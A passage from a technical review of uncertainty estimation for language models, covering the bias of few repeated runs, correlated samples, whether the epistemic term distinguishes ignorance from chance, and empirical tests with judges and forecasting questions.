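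Climate scientists face the same problem when they compare several models, each run several times. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) compared up to five models with five runs each, and measured uncertainty by variance. A fifth of the variance within each model showed up as apparent disagreement between models. Subtracting that fifth reduced the measured disagreement but didn't change the study's conclusions.

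A fixed number of model calls must therefore be split between traces and votes. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) shows that, in a similar nested calculation, the bias is inversely proportional to the number of inner samples and the variance to the number of outer samples. With votes as the inner samples and traces as the outer ones, halving the overall error takes about four times as many traces and twice as many votes per trace, or eight times as many votes in total. If the service provides the probability of the answer token, reading it after each trace avoids the vote bias with far less computation.

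### Splits that a few runs can't produce

A small number of runs also limits which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are possible. If the aleatoric term is zero with five runs, every run must give a probability of 0 or 1, so the mean prediction is a multiple of 0.2 and the total uncertainty can only be 0, 0.722 or 0.971 bits. A total of 0.5 bits with no aleatoric part is therefore impossible with five runs, though it would be possible with an unlimited number.

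Christensen and colleagues mapped these gaps using their result that the aleatoric term is lowest when at most one run is uncertain. If that run's probability is s, the aleatoric term is h(s)/K. Since h(s) is at most 1 bit, the combinations ruled out by using only K runs all have aleatoric terms below 1/K bits, which is 0.2 bits for five runs and 0.05 bits for twenty.

This restriction matters most when the model is confident. If the mean prediction of five runs is 0.02, the five probabilities add up to 0.1. They differ most when four are 0 and one is 0.1, which gives an aleatoric term of h(0.1)/5 = 0.094 bits out of a total of 0.141. At most 34% of the uncertainty can therefore be epistemic.

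| Mean prediction | Largest epistemic share, 5 runs | Largest epistemic share, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 34% | 66% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 55% |

A low epistemic share on a question with a mean prediction of 0.01 may therefore be due more to the number of runs than to the model.

### Why larger models disagree less

Christensen and colleagues use this limit to help explain epistemic collapse, the tendency of the epistemic term to shrink as models grow. They trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters on small photographs and handwritten digits. They got several predictions per image, either by training several networks or by randomly switching off units in a single network. Larger classifiers were more accurate and had less of both kinds of uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty fell faster. Its share of the total dropped to about 20% for the largest models.

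Larger models also made more predictions close to certainty, where the limit requires the aleatoric term to be larger than the epistemic one. Using more networks raised the epistemic share, as the theory predicts. Part of this rise is expected from the 1/K bias alone, so Christensen and colleagues applied the jackknife to these results. They proved the limit only for two classes, but their classifiers had more, and they say the limit is not the only cause of the collapse.

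In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that, on a set of small photographs, the epistemic term was low for large networks trained on few images. The limit alone doesn't obviously explain this pattern. A large network can fit a few images in many ways, so copies of it should disagree a lot about new ones. They also used the term to recognise pictures of a kind that the networks had never seen, and for large networks with little training data it did worse than chance.

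Another possible cause is averaging inside the model. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided neural networks into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured disagreement between the groups. The disagreement vanished as the groups grew, although the individual networks were as varied as before. Kirsch suggests that a large network behaves like one of these groups, because its layers average over many internal units. Splitting large image models into smaller parts recovered some of the lost disagreement. This supports the idea, though Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible.

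None of these experiments varied reasoning traces, but Kirsch's arithmetic would apply to any trace that weighs several possibilities before giving a number. Suppose each run on the bent coin considered four independent guesses at its bias and reported their average. The true epistemic term would fall from 0.531 to 0.126 bits, although the model would know no more about the coin. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest, in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, that a long trace may explore and discard alternatives that would appear only across several runs of an ordinary model.

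### Choosing the number of runs

With exact probabilities, ten runs usually reduce the bias to about a tenth of the epistemic term, and twenty to about a twentieth. Rare lines of reasoning may require more runs. If 10% of traces lead to a different conclusion, the chance of missing all of them is 35% with ten runs, 12% with twenty and 4% with thirty. If the sample misses them all, no correction can help, because the sampled runs all agree.

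Del and colleagues measured the benefit of extra runs for three open reasoning models. They scored how well two simple signals separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC. These are their averages for science and engineering questions:

| Runs | Agreement between answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.666 | 0.758 |
| 5 | 0.732 | 0.779 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.783 |

Stated confidence improved little after five runs, while agreement was still improving at eight. This is partly because two answers can only agree or disagree, whereas even a single stated confidence carries some information. Neither signal is the epistemic term, but the difference suggests that yes/no answers alone require more runs than probabilities do.

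A bootstrap interval shows how much the split depends on which runs happened to come up. To compute one from K runs, the user draws K of them at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the split. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. With nested sampling, the user should resample whole traces together with their votes.

The interval is unreliable with very few runs. Resampling the scattered set cannot give an epistemic term above 0.268 bits, because no resample contains a probability outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8. If all the runs agree, the interval has zero width no matter how few runs there are.

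**Correlated runs.** Runs sent as separate requests are independent draws from the model's own distribution, so ten of them really do measure that distribution ten times. But they are not ten independent opinions about the correct answer, since a gap in the model's knowledge affects them all. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged ten times over whether each of a set of answers was correct. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, N ratings are worth

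N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. For one model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure only from 1.116 to 1.123.

Using different models helps less when their errors are correlated. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) cites a case in which nine different models acting as judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth only about two independent votes.

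When an average over a set of questions is used to make a claim about questions in general, the sample size is the number of questions, not the number of runs. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 short scenarios and 30 runs of each. The repeated runs were nearly identical, so treating all 6,750 runs as separate data points would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

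The bias gets worse if the runs depend on each other, for example because a service reuses earlier output. A correlation of ρ between runs on the same question multiplies their expected variance by a further factor of 1 − ρ, and adding runs doesn't correct this.

Epistemic terms computed from different numbers of runs are not comparable without a correction. For the bent coin, the average is 0.432 bits with five runs and 0.508 with twenty, so a user who raised K from five to twenty between two tests would see a rise of about 17% with no change in the model. The same problem can occur within a single test if some runs fail or return unreadable answers, because some questions then have fewer usable runs than others.

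The simplest solution is to use the same number of runs for every question. If one question has twenty runs and another has five, the user can repeatedly draw five of the twenty without repeats, compute the epistemic term each time and average the results. Both estimates then have the bias of a five-run estimate. With nested sampling, the number of votes per trace must also match. Otherwise, the question with fewer votes per trace will tend to show more disagreement between traces, even if its traces are equally consistent.

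## Can the epistemic term tell ignorance from real chance?

Sampling a model more times measures the disagreement among its answers more precisely, but it doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge or the event is a matter of chance. Checking the epistemic and aleatoric labels requires comparing them with the truth.

### A definition tied to the truth

Let p* be the true probability of "yes". It is 0.5 for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and 0 or 1 for a football match that is already over. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define total uncertainty as the forecast's expected log loss when the answer really follows p*. For a yes/no question with mean prediction p̄, this loss has two parts:

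−p* log p̄ − (1 − p*) log(1 − p̄) = h(p*) + D(p*‖p̄).

The true aleatoric uncertainty is h(p*), the entropy that remains for someone who knows p*. The true epistemic uncertainty is the divergence D(p*‖p̄), the extra loss from forecasting p̄ instead of p*.

| Runs | Truth | Aleatoric term | True aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half give 0, half give 1 | Fair coin, not yet tossed | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
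| All give 0.9 | p* = 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 2.54 bits |
| All give 0.5 | Fair coin, not yet tossed | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All give 0.5 | Match already over | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 | Match already over | 0.595 bits | 0 bits | 0.405 bits | 1 bit |

In the first row, the epistemic and aleatoric labels are swapped. Every run is badly wrong about the coin, but the mistakes cancel and the mean is exactly right. In the second row, the runs all give the same bad forecast, so the epistemic term is zero even though the forecast's error is 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) = 2.54 bits. The aleatoric term is right only because probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same entropy.

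The third and fourth rows have identical runs and therefore the same split, which is correct for the coin but wrong for the match. The same problem arises with a single coin if someone tosses it and hides the result under a cup. The toss changes p* from 0.5 to 0 or 1, so the full bit of uncertainty changes from chance to ignorance, but the model gets no new information that would change its answers.

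### When the answer is settled

If the answer is settled, h(p*) is zero, and the error is the negative log of the forecast probability of the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two results about entropy in this case.

High entropy guarantees some error. If h(p̄) is at least 0.722 bits, neither answer has a probability above 0.8, so the error is at least −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits. When the entropy is 1 bit, both answers have a probability of 0.5, and the error is exactly 1 bit whichever is right.

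Low entropy doesn't guarantee this, since a model can be confidently wrong. But a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often. Suppose its average loss is 0.3 bits, and 70% of its forecasts give one of the answers a probability of at least 0.9. Each of these confident forecasts has a loss of at least −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits if it is wrong. If a share w of them are wrong, they add at least w × 0.7 × 3.32 bits to the average loss. That average is 0.3 bits, so w is at most 13%. The other 87% or more have an error of at most 0.15 bits. The average loss has to be measured on similar questions with known answers, so this reasoning gives no assurance about unfamiliar kinds of questions.

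The epistemic term can't exceed the total uncertainty, so a large epistemic term also guarantees an error, but it is a weaker warning than a large total. For the football match, an epistemic term of 0.405 bits guarantees an error of only 0.12 bits, while the total of 1 bit shows that the error is 1 bit. Tomov and colleagues add that if each member of an ensemble is accurate on average, the members' own entropies are close to zero. The epistemic term is then almost equal to the total, and a low value is usually a good sign.

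For a settled fact, then, the "aleatoric" term also measures ignorance. It is 0.595 bits for the match, and a newspaper report would remove all of it. If all four runs had given 0.5, the epistemic term would be zero, but the report would be just as useful. Agreement between the runs is therefore no evidence that a search wouldn't help.

For questions of fact, total uncertainty is a better guide to ignorance than the epistemic term, provided the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if its 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) show in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that such a model's average loss equals its average entropy, because each answer comes up as often as forecast. When the facts are settled, none of that loss is due to chance, so all of it is the model's error.

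### When the answer is open

A forecast of 0.7 for an event that hasn't happened yet has zero error if p* is 0.7, but an error of −log₂ 0.3 = 1.74 bits if the event is impossible. Any number computed from the forecast alone is the same in both cases.

Tomov and colleagues prove this in general. For any forecast over K possible answers, the error is zero if the true distribution p* equals the forecast, and at least log K (1 bit for two answers) if p* makes the answer with the lowest forecast probability certain. So no function of the forecast alone can measure the error without some restriction on p*.

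The same argument applies to the epistemic term. However much the runs differ, p* may happen to equal their mean, as it does for the coin in the first row of the table.

These proofs rule out a guarantee, but entropy will still track error fairly well on average if most of the questions people ask have settled answers. Outside knowledge about p* also helps, because the difficulty comes from not knowing how much chance a question involves. Tomov and colleagues point out that if someone knows all the answers are equally likely, they can calculate the error exactly from the forecast, and low entropy then indicates a large error. A forecast of 0.9 for a fair coin has an error of 0.74 bits.

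Chance may also make errors more likely. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026), Zucchet, Lee and Linderman argue that the more ambiguous a next-token distribution is, the harder it is for a neural network to learn accurately. They attribute this partly to the capacity needed to store such a distribution and the training steps needed to fit it. If the same holds for whole answers, models will tend to be least accurate on questions that involve a lot of real chance, where their entropy is hardest to interpret.

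### A test with several right answers

To see how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with more than one right answer and a value of p* for each answer. No existing data set had both, so they adapted two, MAQA and AmbigQA. They reworded each question to ask for a single answer, counted how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia, and used each answer's share of the mentions as its p*. One question asks for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*. Elsa had 188 mentions and Anna had 91, so p* is 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. This gave them 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For comparison, they used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, which have one right answer each.

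They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without extra training to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 30 times, and the researchers grouped answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. For the epistemic term, they compared the answer distributions of the three models, whereas repeated sampling compares runs of one model. They also trained small networks, called probes, to predict the error from a model's internal activations.

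Each score below is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty also has the larger true error. Chance is 0.5, and the ranges show the spread across models.

| Measure | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one model's answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Epistemic term across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Probes of internal activations | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.56–0.65 |

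On MAQA, ranking the questions by the epistemic term was no better than ranking them at random. The activation probes did slightly better but were still poor.

On AmbigQA, entropy identified the questions on which Gemma 3 12B had an error above 1 bit with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.56 on MAQA and 0.93 on TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues attribute the better result than on MAQA to the many AmbigQA questions on which one answer has nearly all the probability. That fits their theory, since those questions have little aleatoric uncertainty.

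Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion-parameter version, the score for entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. The suggested reason is that small models have often learned none of the right answers and produce an arbitrary variety of wrong ones, so their entropy reflects ignorance. Larger models have learned more of the right answers, so their entropy is more likely to reflect that a question has several.

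The weakest part of the experiment is that it takes the true probability of an answer, p*, from how often Wikipedia mentions it, and those counts don't measure the chance of anything. A model that always names Elsa is always right, but by this measure its error is about 1.3 bits. This is a problem for the instruction-tuned models, which gave the same answer every time on most questions. The entropy results were similar when the researchers took p* from two other text collections and when they allowed for errors in the counts, but these checks still treat frequency in text as the truth.

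None of the questions was a yes/no question either, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about repeated runs. The proofs are stronger evidence, and they hold for two possible answers as well as for many.

### Errors that every run shares

When all the runs give 0.9 and the true probability is 0.1, the runs don't disagree, so disagreement can't reveal the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this kind of error invisible and measure how much of a model's error shows up as disagreement.

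Their method averages the predictions' log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where the standard split averages the probabilities. For the four runs on the football match, the log-odds cancel out and the combined forecast is 0.5. Whichever side won, this forecast loses 1 bit, and the separate runs lose 1.53 bits on average. Combining them therefore reduces the loss by 0.53 bits, which is the visible part of the error, and the remaining 1 bit is invisible. Only about a third of the average run's error shows up as disagreement. The visible part is close to the epistemic term when the runs give similar probabilities, but here the epistemic term is smaller, at 0.405 bits.

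A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have a large error that the epistemic term doesn't detect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and predicts each word by its overall frequency. A football equivalent is a model that gives the home side a 60% chance in every match, in a league where home sides win 60% of the time. All the runs agree, so the epistemic term is zero and the full 0.971 bits of uncertainty per match count as aleatoric, even when the matches are already over and all of that uncertainty comes from missing knowledge.

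Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared language models of similar size that had different random seeds or somewhat different training, and scored them on predicting the next token of recent text. Both parts of the error shrank as the models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster. According to the fitted curves for the Delphi family, a model with ten times as many parameters has about 37% less visible error and about 53% less invisible error.

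Larger models therefore disagree less, as Christensen and colleagues found for image classifiers, but the remaining disagreement can account for a larger share of their error. That share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have.

Shared training hides more of the error. According to the formula that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, models that split halfway through training disagree about 63% less than separately trained models. The formula doesn't cover repeated runs of one model, because their weights are identical, but these runs share all of their training and any errors that came from it.

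Better training can remove the disagreement without removing the uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves this for networks that all learn the best possible forecast. In its example of a fact that the training data don't reveal, every network forecasts 0.5, so their disagreement is zero even though the mutual information is still 1 bit. The paper also shows that when networks fit a fixed data set exactly, their disagreement depends on the scale of their random starting weights, which the developer chooses. Sampling temperature similarly affects how much repeated runs disagree.

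*Subjective Risk Decomposition* adds the missing comparison with the truth as a third term, which it calls grounding:

average of [−p_k log p* − (1 − p_k) log(1 − p*)] = D(p̄‖p*) + epistemic term + aleatoric term.

The left-hand side is how surprising the runs' predicted answers would be to someone who knew p*. When every run gives 0.9 and p* is 0.1, grounding is 2.54 bits, the epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is 0.47 bits. Of these three terms, only grounding depends on p*, so a user can't compute it from the runs. Grounding also takes the arguments of the divergence in the opposite order from Tomov and colleagues' definition. For a settled fact, this order makes grounding infinite unless the forecast gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1, so their definition is more useful for questions of fact.

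### Conflict or ignorance?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object to the epistemic term even as a description of what a forecaster believes. They list properties that a measure of ignorance should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them.

Their main example is a forecaster who knows nothing about a bent coin and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The mean is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The aleatoric term is the average entropy over all possible values of p:

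∫₀¹ h(p) dp = 2 ∫₀¹ (−p ln p) dp = 2 × ¼ = ½ nat, or 0.72 bits.

This leaves an epistemic term of only 0.28 bits. A second forecaster knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. The mean is again 0.5, but each possibility has zero entropy, so the epistemic term is 1 bit. The second forecaster knows more about the coin, yet has an epistemic term more than three times as large. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

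They also object that the term changes when a belief shifts without widening. A uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 has an epistemic term of 0.039 bits, and one between 0.45 and 0.85 has 0.043. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.08, which doesn't match the formula.) The term rises because entropy gives extra weight to differences near 0 and 1. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* proves that, among measures of disagreement derived from proper losses, only those based on squared error are unaffected by such shifts. Requiring this property therefore means choosing squared error over log loss.

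The main example has a weakness, because two of the required properties conflict. Under the first, epistemic uncertainty is highest for the uniform belief. Under the strict form of the second, it rises whenever a belief spreads out around the same mean. Replacing each value p in the uniform belief with 1, with probability p, or with 0 otherwise gives an even split between 0 and 1. Each replacement averages p, so this only spreads the belief out. The second property therefore requires the split to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform belief, which contradicts the first. Wimmer and colleagues list the second property as one that mutual information violates, but mutual information satisfies it, because spreading a belief out lowers the average of a concave function such as h.

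Wimmer and colleagues' criticism of the aleatoric term is harder to answer. For the forecaster who knows nothing, the entropy of the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. The 0.72 bits are an average over the forecaster's belief, so they are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true value. They argue that ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum at the start of learning. On a common scale, subtracting one from the other would then give zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the coin were fair. They suggest that the difference could at best be a lower limit on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

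They tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, using between 1% and 100% of the training data. The noise in the images was the same throughout, so a good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty shouldn't fall as training data is added. In three of the four tests, the aleatoric term started high and fell, so much of its early value was evidently ignorance that more data could remove.

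Another test used classifiers trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones. When the researchers showed them irregular polygons, which belong to neither class, one method assigned almost all the added uncertainty to the epistemic term, but the other, an ensemble of separately trained networks, increased both terms.

### What the term was designed to measure

Houlsby and colleagues used the epistemic term to choose which examples to label, and it doesn't need to measure ignorance for that purpose. If the forecaster's beliefs form a well-specified posterior, the term is the expected information gain, which is how much the forecaster learns about the hypotheses, on average, from observing one answer.

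The two coins show the difference. One toss of the coin with identical sides reveals which kind it is, so it provides 1 bit. One toss of the completely unknown coin provides much less. If it lands heads, the probability density over p changes from 1 everywhere to 2p, and the information gained is

∫₀¹ 2p log₂(2p) dp = 0.28 bits.

Tails gives the same amount. The values exactly measure how much the forecaster learns from a single toss, though they looked odd as measures of ignorance. A forecaster who knows nothing has plenty to learn but needs many tosses to learn it.

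*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives an example in which gaining information raises the epistemic term. Two fair coins land out of sight, and the question is whether the first shows heads. At this point, learning the second coin's side would provide 0 bits about the first. Then a reliable witness reveals whether the two coins match. Learning the second coin's side would now settle the question, so the epistemic term with respect to that coin rises from 0 to 1 bit. The total uncertainty about the first coin is still 1 bit.

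Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, distinguish this short-term gain from the amount of uncertainty that unlimited data would remove. Under suitable assumptions, the epistemic term estimates both, but it can estimate the second badly. For the unknown coin, the estimated reduction is 0.28 bits. Unlimited tosses would remove none of the uncertainty if the coin is fair and the whole bit if it always lands heads.

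In simulations with models simple enough for exact calculation, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the epistemic term tracked the short-term gain more closely than the long-term reduction, and that it estimated both better with more data. They suggest this may explain why choosing examples by the epistemic term produced better models in the active learning tests they examined, even though total entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-term reduction. Active learning usually looks only a step or so ahead, so the short-term gain is what matters there. They don't claim that this holds in every setting.

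One proposed way to measure how far uncertainty is reducible is to specify the new data, then subtract the expected uncertainty after seeing those data from the current uncertainty. This works for any method that turns data into predictions, including a language model that reads documents in its prompt, and it doesn't require a posterior. Estimating the reduction in advance is harder, because the forecaster has to predict what the new data will contain, and a model that is wrong about the question may well be wrong about the data too.

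The epistemic term from repeated runs can be read as information gain only to the extent that the runs behave like draws from a posterior. When they do, a high epistemic term identifies questions whose answers would best show which lines of reasoning to trust, which helps someone decide what to check first. The term does not measure the size of the forecasts' error. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that measuring the error requires comparing the forecasts with evidence from outside the model.

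## Does the split predict a model's mistakes in practice?

A user who can't check every answer wants to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Total uncertainty already ranks them, since a model is usually more likely to be wrong when its mean prediction is 0.55 than when it is 0.95. The epistemic term helps only if it ranks mistakes better than total uncertainty does, or improves that ranking when combined with it.

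The split might not predict mistakes any better than total uncertainty does. Suppose the mean prediction p̄ is calibrated, both when the runs agree and when they conflict. A user who answers "yes" when p̄ is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise is then wrong with probability p̄ or 1 − p̄, whichever is smaller. Total uncertainty rises and falls with that probability, so it already ranks the questions by how likely the user is to be wrong, and no other score computed from the runs can rank them better.

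For example, five runs that all give "yes" a probability of 0.8 have the same mean prediction as four runs at 1 and one at 0. The total uncertainty is 0.722 bits in both cases, but the epistemic term is zero when the runs agree and 0.722 bits when they conflict. If the mean is calibrated in both cases, "yes" is wrong 20% of the time in each. The epistemic term helps predict mistakes only if the error rates differ, say 15% when the runs agree and 30% when they conflict.

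A direct test would therefore need to run one language model repeatedly on yes/no questions with known answers, record a probability from each run, and compare the epistemic term with the total, h(p̄). Few such tests exist. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 record only votes, compare different models, measure variance instead of entropy, or leave out the comparison with the total.

For yes/no questions, the mutual information between the answer and the run that produced it can be calculated in a few lines of code. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses variance because the mutual information between an answer and a language model's weights has "no tractable estimator" at that scale.

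### Tests of the exact split

The most direct comparison involves image classifiers. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) measured how well different scores identify the images on which a classifier should abstain. The highest class probability did better than the epistemic term. For a yes/no question, the highest probability in the mean prediction gives the same ranking as total uncertainty, so this is evidence for using total uncertainty. The paper's explanation is that mistakes on familiar kinds of images come from both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and the epistemic term leaves out the aleatoric part. The epistemic term was more informative for recognising images from a data set the classifiers had not trained on.

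Researchers who compute the exact split for language models have mostly varied something other than the run. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) draws samples of a model's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a posterior over the possible diagnoses for each case. It compared two ways of approximating that posterior, and the slower one gave much higher epistemic terms. A threshold on the epistemic term for sending cases to a doctor would therefore have to change with the approximation, even for the same patients.

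Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, tested whether the two terms respond to different causes. They gave models a simple two-class task with solved examples in the prompt, then either corrupted the examples' labels or asked about unfamiliar inputs. In large models, corrupted labels raised the aleatoric term and left the epistemic term fairly steady, while unfamiliar inputs did the reverse. In small models, both terms changed in every test. This suggests that the terms can respond to different causes in large models, at least in a setting simple enough for Jayasekera and colleagues' method, but it doesn't show that either term predicts mistakes.

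### A judge that learns from human labels

Developers often use a language model to judge other models' output, and send some of its verdicts to human experts. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asks which verdicts to send. More expert labels can correct the judge when it is wrong about how experts divide on an item, but they won't remove any disagreement among the experts themselves.

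Lail's method applies the exact entropy split, but not to repeated runs:

1. The judge predicts how the experts' labels will be distributed, for example 50% "yes" and 50% "no".
2. A regression, fitted to labels that experts have already given, estimates how far to trust that prediction and expresses the trust as a number of labels.
3. The method adds any real labels for the item to these imaginary ones. The total count determines how wide a range of distributions remains plausible.
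4. It splits the entropy of the next label into the average entropy over that range and the remainder.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two items, and each prediction counts as much as five expert labels. One item has no expert labels yet, and the other has five "yes" and five "no". Both items have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, so ranking by the total can't separate them. The epistemic term is 0.13 bits for the unlabelled item and 0.05 bits for the labelled one, which correctly indicates that a new label would be more informative for the unlabelled item.

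To test the method against a known truth, Lail asked OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. Some descriptions said nothing about a die's bias and others came close to stating it. The method also saw between zero and ten real rolls of each die. The true disagreement is the entropy of the die, and the true error is the distance between the estimated and real probabilities. These are the rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relation:

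| Estimate | With true disagreement | With true error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric term | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic term | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each term tracks the quantity it should and is largely unaffected by the other. As the method received more rolls, the average epistemic term fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric term stayed close to its true value. However, the test was favorable because the regression was given each description's level of detail, one of four, which was a fairly direct indicator of how much to trust the judge.

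The judge's stated confidence was almost useless. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 15 when the description made the judge's predictions nearly perfect.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people labelled whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Lail revealed up to ten labels per pair, used each rule to choose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling, and measured how much error the new labels removed.

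| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic term | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing pairs by the epistemic term removed 83% more error than choosing them by the total, and the 95% interval for the difference, 1.7 to 11.9, excludes zero. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. Lail explains that the regression gave the judge's predictions almost the same weight on every pair, equivalent to about five labels, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label counts. In simulations where every prediction had the same weight and every item had the same number of labels, the epistemic term had no advantage over the total.

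This is the best evidence that the epistemic term can beat total entropy for a language model, but the advantage came from human labels. Repeated runs don't show how much evidence supports each answer, so a model that has read a hundred reports of a football match could give the same set of probabilities as one that has read none.

### Panels of judges

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, come closer to repeated runs. They used panels of five to seventeen different models, each of which gave a probability for one of two verdicts. They then scored how well several measures identified the items on which the panel's majority verdict was wrong. These are the AUROCs:

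| Benchmark | Judges | Vote entropy | Entropy of the mean probability | Average uncertainty of single judges | New risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.647 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval | 6 | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| MMLU | 17 | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.693 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.498 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.603 | 0.632 |

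The entropy of the mean probability is total uncertainty computed across judges instead of runs. It beat vote entropy on every benchmark, by 0.044 on average, so the probabilities contain useful information that the votes lack.

The average uncertainty of single judges closely resembles the aleatoric term, but it uses the probability of each judge's preferred verdict instead of entropy. Total uncertainty also includes disagreement between judges, and it did better on four of the five benchmarks, so disagreement seems to help when added to the judges' own uncertainty. The exception, LLMEval², had only 40 test items, and its scores varied a great deal between trials. Ba and colleagues had the probabilities needed to compute the epistemic term on its own, but did not test it.

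Their new score, SCUR, is designed to catch mistakes that most of the panel shares. It predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' answers, and assigns a higher risk when the panel is undecided or a judge departs from the prediction. Where the data allow, it also raises the risk score when verdicts change after the researchers reword the instructions or swap the order of the two answers. In one Chatbot Arena case, every judge chose the same wrong answer, but their verdicts were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed the problem.

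Disagreement between models can also help choose which models to average. Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025) did this for yes/no prediction tasks in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Multi-LLM Uncertainty Estimation*. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has the same formula as the epistemic term. The chosen groups were better calibrated than single models or a simple average of all the models. The improvement came from a better mean prediction, so it doesn't show that the divergence itself identifies mistakes.

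### Repeated forecasts

Studies of forecasting usually measure disagreement by the variance of the runs. Their results probably carry over to the epistemic term fairly well. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) ran small neural networks many times on the same inputs, and the standard deviation and the epistemic term ranked at least 92% of pairs of cases in the same order. The two measures are most likely to differ when the mean prediction is near 0 or 1, where the entropy formula gives extra weight to small differences.

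In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested variance on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The 1,614 test questions were settled between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. Dai and colleagues measured mistakes by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

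They compared three measures of uncertainty:

- the confidence a model stated after answering
- the variance of its repeated forecasts, with three per question for Claude Sonnet 4 and ten for each of three open models
- the variance predicted by a small language model that they trained for the purpose, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

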